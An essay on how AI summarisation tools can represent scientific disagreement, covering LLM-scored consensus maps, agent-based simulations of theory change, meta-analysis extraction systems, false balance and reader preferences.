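> Of 20 papers on why mountain frogs are declining, 12 point to warming ponds, 5 point to a fungus and 3 reach no conclusion. Eleven of the 12 papers on warming are surveys that found fewer frogs in warmer ponds. The other is an experiment in which fewer tadpoles survived in heated ponds. Three of the 5 papers on the fungus are experiments in which ponds treated with fungicide kept more frogs than untreated ones. No paper tested both explanations in the same ponds.

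The new version is about twice as long. A newcomer can learn from it that more experiments support the less popular explanation and that nobody has compared the two explanations directly. Such a comparison might make a good project.

It has weaknesses too. The fungus gets 22 of the 51 words about evidence, so someone who skims the first sentence could think the field is almost evenly divided. Whether that is false balance depends on how much more an experiment should count than a survey. Mistakes in the records would also appear in the summary as exact-looking numbers. If the tool misread two of the papers on warming as favouring the fungus, the summary would report a split of 10 to 7, and nobody would notice the error without opening the records.

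### A map of rival explanations

*Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* maps opinions in superconductivity research instead of summarizing them in prose. The researchers collected 179,538 publications from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth from each year, about 18,000 papers. Software sorted the abstracts by topic, and physicists refined the topics into nine rival mechanisms. Guided by 25 examples prepared by experts, GPT-5 mini then scored each paper's support for each mechanism from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive). It gave 5,446 papers at least one score above zero.

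The map shows the nine mechanisms separately for each family of materials, and a companion chart shows which experiments go with which mechanism. The physicist with one student to assign could look up how much support crystal vibrations have in copper-based materials, instead of reading one sentence on "other proposals". Papers can also count towards several mechanisms, and each supported 1.79 on average, which a simple vote would not show.

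The researchers rescored 50 random papers with reworded prompts and with different models. The ranking of the mechanisms stayed much the same, and the largest differences were between models. The scores are therefore fairly consistent, but they may not be correct. All the models came from OpenAI, so they may share mistakes.

Keeping only the most cited tenth of papers may favour the majority, because a larger camp has more people to cite its work. Suppose a field has 1,000 papers and 650 of them support the majority view. If 12% of the majority's papers and about 6% of the minority's reach the top tenth, the 100 selected papers split 78 to 22. Even if a map scored all 100 perfectly, it would be as distorted as a summary with a tilt of $g = 2$.

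The researchers also made a second version of the map, in which paper $i$'s score $O_i$ becomes

$$O_i^* = Z\,O_i\,C_i\,\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} e^{-0.05\,(2026-t_j)}.$$

$C_i$ is the paper's number of citations, $N_i$ is the number of techniques it uses, $t_j$ is the year in which technique $j$ appeared, and $Z$ rescales the results. A technique from 2006 counts for 37% as much as one from 2026. This weighting is meant to keep common but indirect measurements from outweighing rarer and more decisive ones, but a technique's age is a crude guide to how decisive it is. Citations also count twice, in selecting the papers and in weighting them, and the system can't distinguish a citation that supports a paper from one that criticises it.

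For elemental superconductors such as lead and mercury, the weighting shifted some support from crystal vibrations to other mechanisms. The researchers interpret this as a sign that reinterpretations are emerging. But physicists consider it settled that crystal vibrations explain these superconductors, so the weighting may have introduced false balance.

### Reporting support separately from predictions

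A map can show how much support a theory has without explaining what the theory predicts. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulated communities that could share these two kinds of information separately. In its example, a simplified version of the dispute between the phlogiston and oxygen theories, both theories predict that burning takes up gas, but the phlogiston theory predicts that the solid loses mass and the oxygen theory that it gains mass.

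In the simulation, a pluralist agent keeps a set of predictions for each theory and a credence in each theory. A monist agent has only one set of predictions, which it adjusts as evidence arrives. When the evidence turns against phlogiston, pluralists go through a period of uncertainty and then change theory. Monists only adjust their predictions, so their beliefs don't show that the explanation has changed.

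In one comparison, burning solids gained mass. Eight agents looked only at mass and eight only at gas uptake. When pluralists shared only their predictions, the mass observers favoured oxygen and the gas observers favoured phlogiston. When they also shared their credences, both groups favoured oxygen.

Another comparison began with 80 rounds in which burning solids lost mass, after which they started to gain it. Four agents had full evidence of the change and 20 had only weak evidence. If $z_i$ is the logarithm of agent $i$'s odds that the oxygen theory is right, its new value after each round is

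$$z_i' = (1-\alpha)\,z_i + \alpha\sum_j W_{ij}\,z_j + s_i.$$

$W_{ij}$ is the weight agent $i$ gives to agent $j$, $s_i$ is how much better the oxygen theory predicted the latest observation, and $\alpha$ is how strongly agents take on one another's credences. With $\alpha$ at only 0.02, the 20 poorly informed agents became almost certain of the oxygen theory. When agents shared predictions but not credences, these agents predicted slightly better than with no communication, but moved towards the oxygen theory more slowly. They changed theory fastest when agents shared both predictions and credences.

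A summary that describes each theory without reporting how well it has done therefore leaves out what changed the agents' minds. But credences can also spread mistakes. The four well-informed agents were right, but an unlucky group in Zollman's model could spread wrong credences in the same way. Predictions help protect against this, because a newcomer can use them to see which experiment would separate the theories. For example, weighing the solid could settle the dispute over phlogiston, but measuring gas uptake never could.

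The simulation doesn't show that separate reporting prevents a community from abandoning a rival theory. Its agents never choose which experiments to run, and both theories remain available throughout, so the community can't abandon one by ceasing to test it. Hallgren and colleagues describe giving agents that choice as a natural next step.

### Effect sizes and study quality

Where studies measure the same thing, a summary can report how large the effect is and how good the studies are, instead of counting papers. One useful quantity is the weight of evidence, which *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses to measure how much each new study moves a model's belief. If $p_{k-1}$ and $p_k$ are the probabilities that a hypothesis is true before and after study $k$, the weight of that study is

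$$w_k = \ln\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} - \ln\frac{p_{k-1}}{1-p_{k-1}}.$$

In the earlier example of 20 small drug trials, a positive result has a weight of about 1.8 and a negative one a weight of about −0.3. One positive trial therefore offsets nearly six negative ones. A reader who saw these weights next to the count of 7 positive and 13 negative trials would be less likely to conclude that the drug doesn't work.

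Language models could do some of the work of a meta-analysis, but *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (2026) explains that they have to match each effect size to the right population, variables, sample size and statistical method. If a model attaches even one effect size for adults to a study of children, the pooled average will be wrong and nothing in the summary will look odd.

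Developers have therefore built in ways to check the work. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents carry out the whole analysis, and users can inspect the reasons for including or excluding each study. Another system, *meta-pipe* (2026), uses standard tools to judge each study's risk of bias and requires a person to review the judgements. It can't reliably read figures, supplementary files or complicated tables. It also departs from guidelines that recommend having two people extract the data independently, and its confidence scores have no proven link to accuracy. Because people still have to do so much checking, the method is better suited to a review that hundreds of doctors will use than to one scientist's quick question.

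*Learning study similarity to investigate heterogeneity in meta-analysis* (2026) proposes using a language model to find groups of similar studies and pooling each group separately, so that a pooled average doesn't hide opposite effects. This doesn't help the superconductor physicist, whose field has no common effect to average.

### The danger of false balance

Tools that look for disagreement may exaggerate it. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces false balance to journalists who, trying to be fair, present both sides even on verifiable facts. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) describes a tool that balances the documents it retrieves and tells the model to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. On a settled question, that would create the same false balance. The prompt asks for disagreement only where a question is contested, but the model must still decide whether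 it is, which is the hardest judgement.

Pressure from sceptical users seems less of a danger. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), none of three models shifted to false balance when users expressed doubts about science. Llama used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus.

Reporting the share of experts who hold each view limits false balance, because readers can see that a majority is 97%. But a tool that gives every view at least one sentence would give a 3% minority at least 10% of a ten-sentence summary. Koehler's readers also judged agreement among experts more accurately from a table of numbers than from the same table with a comment from each side. A tool could therefore show only the numbers when a majority is overwhelming and explain the views in closer disputes, though someone would have to decide how large a majority counts as overwhelming.

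### When disagreement should end

A summary that keeps rival views visible can keep them visible for too long. Suppose chemists had published 100 papers in favour of phlogiston by 1787, and then ten a year, all in favour of oxygen. In 1804, a tool that counted every paper would still find that 37% of them favoured phlogiston. A company that wanted to delay regulation could exploit such a tool by paying for papers on the losing side.

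Counting only the last ten years would remove phlogiston, but it could also remove ideas that scientists had dropped without a fair test. The bacterial theory of ulcers, for example, had almost vanished from the literature by 1953. Reporting when and how an idea was last tested would help scientists tell whether it had failed a good test or a bad one. After 1954, an entry on the bacterial theory could have cited Palmer's study and noted the weakness of his staining method.

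Kitcher's rule for when a community should stop dividing its efforts depends on the probability that each theory is true, and most fields have no agreed estimate of that probability. A tool could instead show how support has changed over time, as the superconductivity researchers did alongside their map, and leave scientists to decide when a dispute is over.

### Whether readers want a single answer

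People say they value several viewpoints but hardly rate answers higher for including them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated answers by 21 language models. On average, they rated the importance of summarising multiple viewpoints at 76 out of 100, below helpfulness at 90 and factual accuracy at 89. But when they compared two answers by the same model later in a conversation, phrases that signalled several viewpoints made almost no difference to their ratings. Longer answers scored higher, so the extra length of the rewritten frog summary might not put readers off.

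The ratings came from ordinary users rather than scientists, and a count of phrases is a rough measure of how well an answer covers a dispute. The result still matters because companies train models partly on ratings like these. If including a second viewpoint doesn't raise an answer's rating, training will do little to encourage it.

Some readers notice when viewpoints are missing. *ConSearcher* (2026) describes a search assistant for online communities that is designed to give answers from different members' points of view. Its developers chose this design after five participants in a study of an earlier AI agent complained that its concise answers lacked diverse perspectives. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read AI summaries alongside user reviews. When the two conflicted, the odds that readers judged the information sufficient were about half as high. That would frustrate someone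 choosing a restaurant, but a scientist choosing a project ought to keep looking when the evidence conflicts.

A summary has to show the disagreement itself, because readers can't be relied on to look it up. People who answered yes-or-no health questions in *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) opened few web pages and did worse when an AI summary above the search results gave a wrong answer. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted an AI fact-checker more used the underlying evidence less. Links to 20 papers will therefore do little for the readers who rely on the summary most.

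Companies may hesitate to show disagreement in their summaries. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), some participants took consistency among ten answers to the same question as a sign of accuracy, and one said that frequent disagreement would lower their trust. A company that wants users to trust its chatbot has an incentive to give one confident answer. The chatbot also has to answer within seconds, and extracting a position from every paper takes longer.

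The makers of specialist tools have more reason to change them. Consensus already shows how papers divide, so it could add study types to its coloured bar without needing to persuade its users that disagreement is interesting. Organisations such as Cochrane already report effect sizes and study quality. A funding agency that wanted to support neglected approaches could pay for a map of a field, which could serve every laboratory at a small cost per reader.

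But if every laboratory consulted the same map, they would all repeat its scoring mistakes and be limited by its choice of papers. An agency could pay for two maps, made with models from different companies, and restrict only one of them to highly cited papers. Where the maps differed about a mechanism, physicists would know to read the papers.
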